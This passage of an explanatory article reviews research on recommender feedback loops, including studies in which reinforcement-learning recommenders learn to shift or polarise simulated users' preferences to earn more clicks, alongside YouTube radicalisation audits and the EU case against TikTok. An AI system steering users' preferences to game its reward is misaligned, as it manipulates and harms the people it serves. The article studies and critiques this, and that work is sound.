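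After a single round of training, users became slightly too similar, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With constant retraining, every recommender except a random one pushed similarity above the ideal, and it kept rising without making users any better off. Users paired at random also became more alike. Users who benefited least from the system tended to be the most homogenised, as one would expect if a model built around common tastes handles unusual ones badly.

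The same loop can mislead engineers who compare recommenders. They often test whether a new system predicts past clicks that were held back from its training. If an older recommender helped to produce those clicks, the test favours new systems that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting the data, and in preliminary runs the weighting made users better off and less alike. The correction is similar to dividing clicks by showings in the urn, but it requires a record of what the system was recommending at the time, which they urge operators to keep.

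### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Simulated users behave as they are programmed to, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on real users. A large Chinese short-video platform ran the experiment from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform had more than 400 million daily users, who on average received about 400 videos and spent 1.8 hours on the app each day.

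The platform wanted to discourage late-night viewing, or at least to appear to. It had 28 celebrities record friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It then randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the reminder videos' ranking scores for these users. The bonus did not guarantee that a user would be shown a reminder, and it ended once they had been shown one, so nobody received more than one boosted video.

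Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from the treatment group and half from the control group. In the treatment group 18.48% received a reminder, against 2.26% in the control group. Over the campaign week, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's and its total use was 2.18% higher, the opposite of the campaign's intended effect.

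The difference also outlasted the campaign. These figures come from weekly totals, so the first row differs slightly from the daily results above.

| | Late-night use, treatment against control | Total use, treatment against control |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no clear difference |

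There is strong statistical evidence for the late-night effect in every week. The effect on total use is weaker after the campaign, and in three of the following six weeks it is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

Two checks suggest that the bonus worked as designed. It had no measurable effect on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the experiment, or on live-stream viewing, which the video ranker does not control.

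Most of the treatment group never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger than the average effect. Luo and colleagues estimate that their late-night use rose by 92.85%. That percentage is hard to take literally, because its baseline is the late-night use of an average user. Only people on the app in the small hours could get the boosted video, and they presumably already used the app far more at night than average.

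### What did the algorithm learn?

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". If a system underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it shows few of them and so collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. The campaign forced the system to show videos it would normally have left out. People responded well, and their responses became training data, so the model had changed by the time the bonus ended.

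In their formal model, the system revises its policy only when the evidence moves its estimate far enough to make a revision worthwhile. In an invented example, celebrity material makes up 20% of a user's feed, the user's ideal share is 50%, and the system acts only when its estimate moves by more than 10 points. If ordinary data close a fifth of the gap, the estimate moves 6 points and the share stays at 20%. If the campaign's data close half of it, the estimate moves 15 points and the share rises to 35%. The share stays there after the campaign because the system's estimate has changed.

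The main evidence is a change in what the system recommended. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations that went to games was 3.89% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and the share for anime was 2.45% higher, while the shares for books and cars were lower. These are relative changes in small shares, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Across 38 categories, the ones that tended to appear in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment gained the most.

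The celebrities may instead have acted as advertisements and made people want more of such material. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured the proportion of recommended videos that people played. It rose in almost every category, but not noticeably more in those close to celebrity entertainment, where advertising should have had its largest effect. They concede that the videos might have made people fonder of the platform in general, but live-stream viewing did not change, which is evidence against this.

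They also expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity material, because the system should have had the most left to learn about them. The estimates roughly match this, with increases of 1.13% and 1.71% in the middle groups and no increase among the heaviest viewers. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant, so this result adds little evidence.

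Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.58% in the weeks after the campaign, far less than games, although one would expect it to gain most if the system had learned that people liked celebrities. Another possible explanation is that the campaign kept some people up late, staying up became a habit, and people awake at 3 a.m. receive more games and anime than people watching at lunchtime. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed. That objection holds only if people watch much the same things at night as during the day. Comparing feeds at the same hour would help show which explanation is right.

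The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a tiny change in ranking raised late-night use for at least two months. The algorithm's learning plausibly made the increase last, but Luo and colleagues inferred this from the feeds and did not observe the model changing. They describe the new feeds as better matched to users, by which they mean that people watched more, even though the campaign's stated purpose was to reduce viewing.

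### Creators adapt too

So far we have assumed that the ranking doesn't affect which videos get made. In practice, creators can see what gets shown and make more of it.

In a simple game, two creators compete for 1,000 showings. Each can make good videos, which 3% of viewers engage with, or provocative ones, which 4% engage with but few viewers are glad to have seen. The system divides the showings in proportion to engagement.

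| One creator's showings | If the rival makes good videos | If the rival makes provoking videos |
|---|---|---|
| Makes good videos | 500 | 429 |
| Makes provoking videos | 571 | 500 |

Provoking videos get 71 more showings whatever the other creator makes, so two creators who care only about reach will both make them. Each then gets 500 showings, as before, and the viewers are worse off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

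Suppose each creator would give up 100 showings for the satisfaction of making good videos. Both will keep making them, because switching gains only 71. Then the operator changes the rule so that the video with higher engagement gets all the showings, with ties split equally. Switching now gains a creator 500 showings whatever the other does, so both switch, even though they value making good videos as much as before.

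Creators can also make a chance result of the urn permanent. Suppose a platform pools everyone's clicks in one urn, and two creators each choose between football and cooking. If football has more than two thirds of the showings, half of the football audience is larger than the whole cooking audience, so both choose football. If the urn starts with one click in each category, one category ends up with more than two thirds of the showings in two cases out of three. The other category then has no creators, so users cannot correct the system by clicking on it. A real platform starts with more data, but early popularity can still have large effects. Luo and colleagues cite the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which minor social cues cascaded into arbitrary successes in an artificial market.

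Real creators seem to adapt too, as with the misleading thumbnails on YouTube and the negative campaigning that European parties blamed on Facebook's ranking. Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix now produce their own material based on what their customers have watched, and suggest that recommenders may therefore change what is available to choose from. These examples don't show how much of the change comes from individuals adapting their style. Some of it could come from people who were always provocative gaining an audience while others gave up, which would look the same in a feed.

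### Why a short A/B test misses these effects

A/B tests compare averages, which can completely hide the urn's effect. Suppose the test group's recommendations come from the urn and the control group's come from coin tosses. Football makes up about half of the showings in both groups, and clicks are equal too, since these users click on everything. But many people in the test group have feeds dominated by one category, and nobody will notice unless they look at how individuals vary.

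Other effects become clear only over time. Chaney and colleagues found that homogenisation increased with every round of retraining, so a test that ends after a round or two would catch only the start of it. If the Chinese platform had stopped measuring when its campaign ended, it would have seen that the reminders backfired, but staff could reasonably have assumed that the problem stopped when the reminders did.

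A longer test still needs a control group that the change does not affect. The Chinese platform's recommender learns from all its users together, so the treatment group's clicks could have altered what the control group saw. Luo and colleagues think this effect was small, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group. They also think it would make their estimates too low.

Creators are harder to separate than users, because each video is shown to users in both groups. In the game above, suppose the operator tests the winner-takes-all rule on 1% of users. Switching to provoking videos would gain a creator about 76 showings, up from 71 but still below the 100 needed to make it worthwhile. Both creators keep making good videos, and the test shows no problem. When the operator applies the rule to everyone, the gain rises to 500 and both creators switch. Even a year-long test would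 not have revealed this, because the creators had no reason to switch until the launch.

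## Can a recommender learn to change its users' preferences?

In the feedback loops described so far, the system showed users what they seemed likely to click on, and their interests changed as a by-product. A recommender might also learn to change users' interests because doing so produces more clicks later. Researchers call the result a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the recommender showed them.

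Whether a recommender could learn to change its users' preferences depends on what its operator rewards. If the operator rewards only the next click, the best item is the one the user is most likely to click on now. If the reward counts all clicks over the next month, an item also gets credit for its effect on later clicks. Some users are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because their choices are more predictable or because more material suits them. Under the month-long reward, a system will therefore score better if it makes its users easier to satisfy, even though nobody asked it to change them.

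### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender shows a user two items, one after the other, and each can be neutral or partisan. The user clicks on a neutral item with probability 0.5. The probability for a partisan item starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.8 once the user has seen one.

| Plan | First item | Second item | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, then neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Neutral, then partisan | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
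| Partisan, then neutral | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Partisan, then partisan | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system that maximises the next click shows a neutral item both times, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. One that maximises total clicks shows two partisan items, losing 0.1 clicks on the first and gaining 0.3 on the second.

Systems that maximise a total over time usually use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over a series of steps. Later rewards normally count for less. If the second click counts for a fraction γ of the first, the partisan plan wins when 0.4 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above one third. The algorithm can find this plan by trying different sequences on enough users and recording which ones got the most clicks, without any concept of partisanship or persuasion.

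A one-step system could also make people more partisan if they happened to click most on partisan items. The two-step system, however, chooses items that change the user over items the user is more likely to click now.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms already change their users' preferences, and favour extreme political views because people who hold them are easier to predict. In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did. Most research on the question uses simulations.

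### Short-sighted training may not prevent it

An obvious precaution is to reward the recommender only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this works. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. The change can be in what users like or in who the users are, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. Either can make clicks easier to predict.

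The researchers built "unit tests", which are tiny problems that offer an algorithm a way to improve its future results by influencing its surroundings. An algorithm passes if it ignores the opportunity. In one test, it plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

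Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a full point at the next step. An algorithm that optimizes only for the present reward should therefore defect, and an ordinary one did.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training. This method trains many copies of an algorithm side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. Copies that happened to cooperate could be ahead when the method compared them, so cooperation spread, although each copy still learned only from its present reward. Large populations and frequent comparisons made failure more likely. In another test, the algorithm had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Population-based training often led the algorithm to guess above 0.5.

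Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes failed even without a population. The researchers set it to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Its previous move was usually the same as its current one, so its estimate for cooperating included rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. They assumed that seeing an article always increases a person's interest in its topic, and that people who like the top article come back more often. Users' interests would therefore change in any case, and the experiment tested whether the training method made them change more. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type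 of user left. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak recommenders could not learn to benefit from changing their users.

The researchers also tried moving the copies between separate environments, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had made. This "context swapping" largely fixed the problem in the unit tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

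Operators do something similar to population-based training when they run A/B tests and keep the version that performs better. In a long test, each user stays with the same version, so a version that made its users easier to satisfy could perform better even if its model was optimized only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not simulate A/B tests, so their results don't show whether this happens.

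### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the problem with a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for opinions that the system cannot see, and it contains two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

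- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → user's opinions → later recorded clicks → reward

The operator intends the first route. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can also increase its reward through the second. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. In the two-step example, partisan items would stay at 0.4 without that effect, and the system would show neutral ones. It shows partisan ones instead, so it exploits tampering. The definition does not depend on whether a machine can have intentions.

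Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning algorithm on five simulated users to see whether it would find the second route. Each episode consisted of 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance of clicking on each other kind. They assumed that showing users items from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's items, up to a 75% chance.

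For the four users who leaned left or right, the algorithm learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the episode identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed items from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed items from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on. The centrist user mostly got centrist items, because the simulation provided no way to polarise that user.

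The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find such a route when one exists, but not that one exists among real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their assumption on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but acknowledge that they greatly simplified it. The simulated users also never got bored or left.

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with the most successful one. It earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the tampering strategy even though others earned about as much. The result also suggests that, in this simulation at least, an operator could have avoided tampering without losing much reward.

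An operator could reward changes in opinion directly. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated agents with that objective, but says the work is not meant to prove that this happens now or is currently possible. Such manipulation would be designed, whereas the designers in the tampering simulation rewarded only clicks.

### Measuring and penalising preference shifts

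One remedy would be to record a user's preferences at the start and reward the system only for items that match those preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that this would serve users badly if they later became interested in politics without the recommender's influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a less rigid version. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then use it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender before that recommender is deployed. They compare the prediction with "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful.

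They use two safe shifts. In one, preferences stay as they were. In the other, they change as they would if the user received random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender. The test is whether the items chosen under the new system would also have suited the person the user would otherwise have become. The distance from a safe shift is

the sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item under actual preferences − its value under safe preferences)

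In the simulation, preferences were directions on a circle. All users began near one direction, and the researchers made users' choices more predictable in two other regions, so that moving users there would improve the recommender's results. They also assumed that users drift towards preferences that suit what they expect to see. The table gives the total value of the items users chose.

| Preferences used to judge the items | One-step system | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
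|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users began with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those random recommendations would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning scored highest on engagement, the measure that platforms use, but what it showed users had no value by their original preferences. The one-step system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far. Adding the two safe-shift measures to the objective largely prevented the shift. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that few operators would accept willingly, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight.

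These figures come from users whose behaviour the researchers knew exactly. When they instead trained and evaluated the systems with a model learned from records, the penalised system still scored higher. However, the learned model overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. An operator relying on such a model would identify the worse system but underestimate how bad it was.

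### Do deployed systems look far enough ahead?

Large platforms use reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a YouTube system from 2019 that used a summary of a person's watch history to choose from roughly a million videos. The system was only part of the recommender, and YouTube judged it by how long people spent watching. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a trial on 40 million users of a video platform that compared reinforcement learning with a one-step system. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. But RecoMind optimizes only over a single session, which leaves little time for slow changes in what people want.

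Some operators optimise for longer-term results. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator, and tested it on 20% of its short-video users in late 2024. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), weekly retention rose by 0.021%, or about two more returning users for every 10,000. Kuaishou has 400 million daily users, and 0.02% of them is 80,000, far fewer than the millions of extra active users that the paper equates with a gain of this size.

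Optimising retention directly is difficult because return visits are relatively rare, come late and are hard to trace to a particular earlier recommendation, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a Pinterest paper by Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026). Pinterest's engineers therefore looked for signs within a session that someone would come back. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week, about 4% of whom then became regular users. Saving images and following chains of related images predicted this change better than quickly browsing many topics, although the predictions were only moderately accurate.

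The engineers now give each recommendation credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, with less credit for later ones. Pinterest has deployed rewards of this type in its main feed, search, related images and notifications. Under this rule, an image that made someone want more images like it would earn the same credit as one that led to something the person already wanted.

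The conditions for learned preference shifts are therefore partly met, but there appears to be no published demonstration that a live recommender has learned to change users' preferences to gain engagement later. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Higher retention is not enough to prove that a recommender has learned to do this, since people also return to services that suit the tastes they already have. The sleep-reminder experiment does not prove it either, because Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the system learning what users already liked.

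### Are preferences too slow and noisy?

zdgroff's main objection was that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would be lost in the noise and outweighed by the gain from showing them what they already want to click on. The two-step example avoids this by making one exposure double the chance of a click. Suppose instead that each partisan item adds one percentage point to the chance of clicking on the next, starting from 40%. Showing only partisan items then beats showing only neutral ones after 21 items. If each adds a hundredth of a point, it takes 2,001. On a platform where people receive 400 videos a day, the first is possible within a session and the second takes five days, so a system that gives credit only within a session could learn the first but not the second.

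Testing on many users partly overcomes the noise. *SWIM* (2026), another Kuaishou paper, reports a week-long test on 5% of traffic that detected a 0.048% change in a retention measure. But an A/B test only has to show that one whole system did better than another, whereas a learning algorithm has to identify which of many recommendations made the difference, the problem Pinterest describes.

Users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, which the simulated users above could not do. People can only resist this way if they notice the drift, which is harder if it takes months.

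A commenter replying to zdgroff offered a simpler explanation for the behaviour Russell describes. People click on extreme political material, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they may become more extreme as a result. An experiment showing that a feed changes political opinions would fit either explanation. The commenter suggested a better test, in which the algorithm chooses between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer people would click on but that polarises those who do. If the algorithm chose the less popular item, that would be evidence for Russell's explanation, provided that nothing else about the item raised later engagement.

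### Which changes of mind are legitimate?

People often want their preferences to change. Someone who watches a good documentary about birds may start wanting to watch more, and few would call that manipulation. A commenter, zdgroff, tried to separate changing people's preferences from giving them information, such as telling them that a channel exists. Ozzie Gooen replied that the line is thin and asked which side disagreements about abortion would fall on.

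Random recommendations are not a neutral standard, because they depend on what the service happens to stock. Carroll and colleagues would rather know how preferences would develop if a person could see and consider everything available, but nobody can do that, so there is no data on it.

Another possibility is to ask users. *Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses an account of manipulation as hidden influence that people cannot endorse on reflection. By that standard, the documentary is fine if the viewer is glad of the new interest. But someone who has become fiercely partisan may also be glad of the change, even if they would have been appalled by it a year earlier. It is not obvious which judgment should count.

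It may be easier to judge how a system influences people than what they end up wanting. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) distinguishes deception, coercion, trading and nudging. An operator can prohibit misleading headlines, for example, without deciding which interests are good. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing a system's incentive to change preferences to rewarding it for keeping them fixed, because people can then still change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. In the two-step example, that would mean giving the first item no credit for making the second more attractive. The user could still become more partisan, but the system would no longer be rewarded for choosing items to cause that change.

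## Do feeds lead people into extreme or harmful material?

A "rabbit hole" is a run of recommendations that grows narrower, more extreme or more harmful as the user engages. These changes can happen separately. A feed can narrow to football without harming anyone, and a feed of sad videos can harm someone even if no video is more extreme than the last. Feeds do narrow, but there is little evidence that YouTube moves most of its viewers towards extremism. There is worrying but incomplete evidence that TikTok keeps showing vulnerable people material that is bad for them.

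### Narrower feeds

Much of this research uses sock-puppet accounts, which are automated or staged accounts used to record what a platform recommends. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 of these accounts with different political leanings and followed trails of recommendations. YouTube tended to recommend videos that matched an account's politics, although it also recommended some moderate and opposing videos. For right-leaning accounts, the match grew closer as the trail went on.

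TikTok's 2025 risk report acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may reduce the range of what people see, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). TikTok calls the result "Concentrated Content".

The political worry is that a narrow feed, or "filter bubble", makes people's opinions more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and altered the recommendations so that some people had a balanced choice and others a slanted one. In ordinary data, a slanted feed may reflect a person's existing tastes. The researchers avoided this problem by deciding who got which feed, so a difference in opinions afterwards would have to come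 from the recommendations.

Four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and more than 130,000 altered recommendations found no consistent effect on people's opinions about policy. The researchers argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say algorithms polarise people.

That seems fair for short exposure, which is all they tested. An experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups can reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.13 standard deviations. If one session moved opinions by 0.01 standard deviations, the experiment would miss it, but the effects of a hundred sessions could add up to a large change, or to nothing if people forget most of what they watch.

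### More extreme videos on YouTube

The best-known study of radicalisation on YouTube, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020), covers 330,925 videos from 349 channels. The researchers sorted the channels into three communities and a comparison group of ordinary media channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses contentious subjects such as race and IQ, the alt-lite entertains white nationalist ideas but disowns the ideology, and the alt-right embraces it.

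Ribeiro and colleagues used more than 72 million comments to follow individual commenters over several years. Many moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, and a large share of those who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on the milder channels.

This shows that people moved but not why, so the researchers also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels, but alt-right videos could be reached only through YouTube's recommendations of channels, not of videos. The recommendations were not personalised, so the researchers could not see what YouTube would have recommended to someone with a long history of watching such material.

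*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube. "Anti-woke" channels became steadily more popular, and their viewers were more likely to visit far-right sites elsewhere, but there was no clear evidence that these channels led people to the far right. The researchers also found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing. People's political viewing on YouTube was similar to their reading on the rest of the web.

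The panel recorded only what people watched on computers, so it missed viewing on phones and recommendations that people ignored. It also could not show what the same people would have watched without a recommender.

Three years later, much of the same team found a way to estimate something close to that, this time with Ribeiro among the authors. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) works as follows:

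1. Several bots watch the same videos, in the same order, as one real user did. YouTube therefore has the same history for each of them.
2. One bot carries on with the videos that the user really watched next.
3. The others stop copying the user and follow a fixed rule, such as choosing from the recommendations in the sidebar.
4. The researchers compare how partisan the videos are from then on.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos. Home page recommendations took longer to adjust.

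YouTube's recommender seems to have pulled partisan viewers towards the middle, at least by then. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" material, and by the end of that year it claimed that Americans were watching 70% less of it through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. A bot study done after the change doesn't measure how the earlier system behaved. The browsing panel covers the earlier years but, for the reasons above, is weaker evidence about cause.

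Haroon and colleagues found no meaningful rise in how extreme the suggested content was as their 100,000 sock puppets followed successive recommendations. But a growing share of recommendations came from channels they classed as problematic, including conspiracy and alt-right channels. That share never exceeded 2.5%, yet more than 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

### Why staged accounts and real users give different answers

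Suppose it takes four clicks to get from an ordinary political video to an extremist one, and each click must be on the most extreme suggestion. A staged account told to click that suggestion will reach the extremist video every time. If real viewers choose it one time in ten at each step, only one in 10,000 will reach the video.

Audits with staged accounts and studies of browsing records can reach different conclusions about YouTube and both be right. If recommendations led to an extremist video in four clicks, but only one viewer in 10,000 followed them there, an auditor with staged accounts would find the route, while browsing records from 300,000 people would show about 30 who took it. Among 100 million viewers, the same rate would mean 10,000 people reached the video, which could matter a great deal if some of them became violent.

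Staged accounts show how the system responds to a certain kind of behaviour, but not how common that behaviour is. They also don't lose interest, search for something else or stop watching as real users do. Browsing records include all of this, but don't separate what people wanted from what the system offered. The counterfactual bots are a compromise, because they start with real histories and then change one thing. But a real history includes videos the person watched because of earlier recommendations, and the method treats these as the user's own taste.

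### Sad videos on TikTok

On YouTube, people usually pick a video from a list. TikTok's "For You" feed plays one video after another, and the user mainly decides how soon to swipe. TikTok's recommender therefore has much more control over what people see, so the results for YouTube may not apply to TikTok.

*Driven into Darkness* (Amnesty International, 2023) reports a test with more than 30 automated accounts set up as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the proportion for accounts that had not. In a smaller test with manually run accounts, more than half of the feed was about mental health struggles within 3 to 20 minutes.

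As with YouTube, these accounts show what the system does for someone who keeps watching such videos. There is also some evidence from real people. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without, using about a million videos that TikTok had shown them over a month. The people with eating disorders received 146% more videos about appearance, 335% more about dieting and 4,343% more "toxic" eating-disorder videos. That is about 44 times as many toxic videos, although the people without eating disorders received very few.

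The result shows that TikTok recommends such videos mostly to the people they are most likely to harm, but not that the videos made anyone ill. People with eating disorders probably watch dieting videos for longer, so the feed would give them more even if it had no effect on their health.

TikTok has better evidence. In late 2021 it announced an update to break up runs of similar videos. It then left the protection off for about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people. Bloomberg reported this from a confidential company document, which El HuffPost's *Un documento interno destapa que TikTok dejó a 15 millones de usuarios* describes. According to *Razkrili dokumente*, a Slovenian account of the same document, TikTok wanted to balance safety with being able to measure the effect on the number of daily users.

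Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022, was one of the people without the protection. His feed had shown him thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness and suicide. His family say he searched mostly for sport and comics. *Razkrili dokumente* rightly cautions that a person's activity on a social network cannot prove that particular videos caused their death. The document is still strong evidence about the feed, because TikTok's own staff examined the account and found that the protection was off by design.

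### The European Commission's findings

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their recommenders. According to the summary in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the subject is, for example, sadness, isolation or body image.

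The European Commission's summary of its case against TikTok describes users being shown more of the same material, although the headline of Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) refers to increasingly harmful videos. When the Commission opened the case in February 2024, its list of concerns included "radicalisation processes", as quoted in BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors* (2024). When reporters later asked about radicalisation, an official answered that the investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026).

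Officials told reporters that they had analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and had obtained internal documents and data. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that they deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as ones from the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video is probably harmless, but the officials were concerned about chains of hundreds or thousands.

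Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission found two main faults in TikTok's protections. The measures for diversifying the feed do not sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear. The "not interested" button may also not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to an explicit request to see less of something.

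A "not interested" button can work exactly as designed and still fail to stop a feed from favouring the kind of video a user rejected. Suppose a feed gives each video one point for every second the user is likely to watch, and subtracts 10 points if she has rejected similar videos. She would probably watch a sad video for 40 seconds and a football video for 20. After she presses "not interested" on a sad video, the next one scores 30 instead of 40, so it still ranks above the football video. If the penalty also fades with time, sad videos will soon score 40 again, which would fit the officials' complaint that the button stops working after a while.

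Officials also said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. New York's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that TikTok's refresh tool reset recommendations for only 200 videos, after which the feed went back to using the person's old history, according to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*. Narayanan estimated that someone who watches for an hour a day over four years sees half a million videos, or roughly 340 per hour. At that rate, the reset would last about 35 minutes of viewing.

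The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change, because TikTok's users engage in other ways with only about one video in twenty. Someone who watches 340 videos in an hour would give TikTok about 17 reactions to work with instead of 340 viewing times. The change would not end the loop either, since the Commission says that liking a video about weight loss also leads TikTok to show more of them.

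TikTok rejects the findings. It told Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort the platform's architecture, and that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. As quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok identifies no specific error, so its response is hard to weigh against the Commission's account. Outsiders can't check the Commission's work either, because it has kept its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

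TikTok's published risk report does not settle whether its feed leads people into harmful material. TikTok's main protection is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may be harmful in large amounts. Isola points out that TikTok does not state in the report how much repetition it allows. TikTok rates the risk as "Medium-High" before its protections and "Medium" after them, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so, as Isola notes, the number of removals does not show whether someone is still being recommended a series of videos on the same theme.

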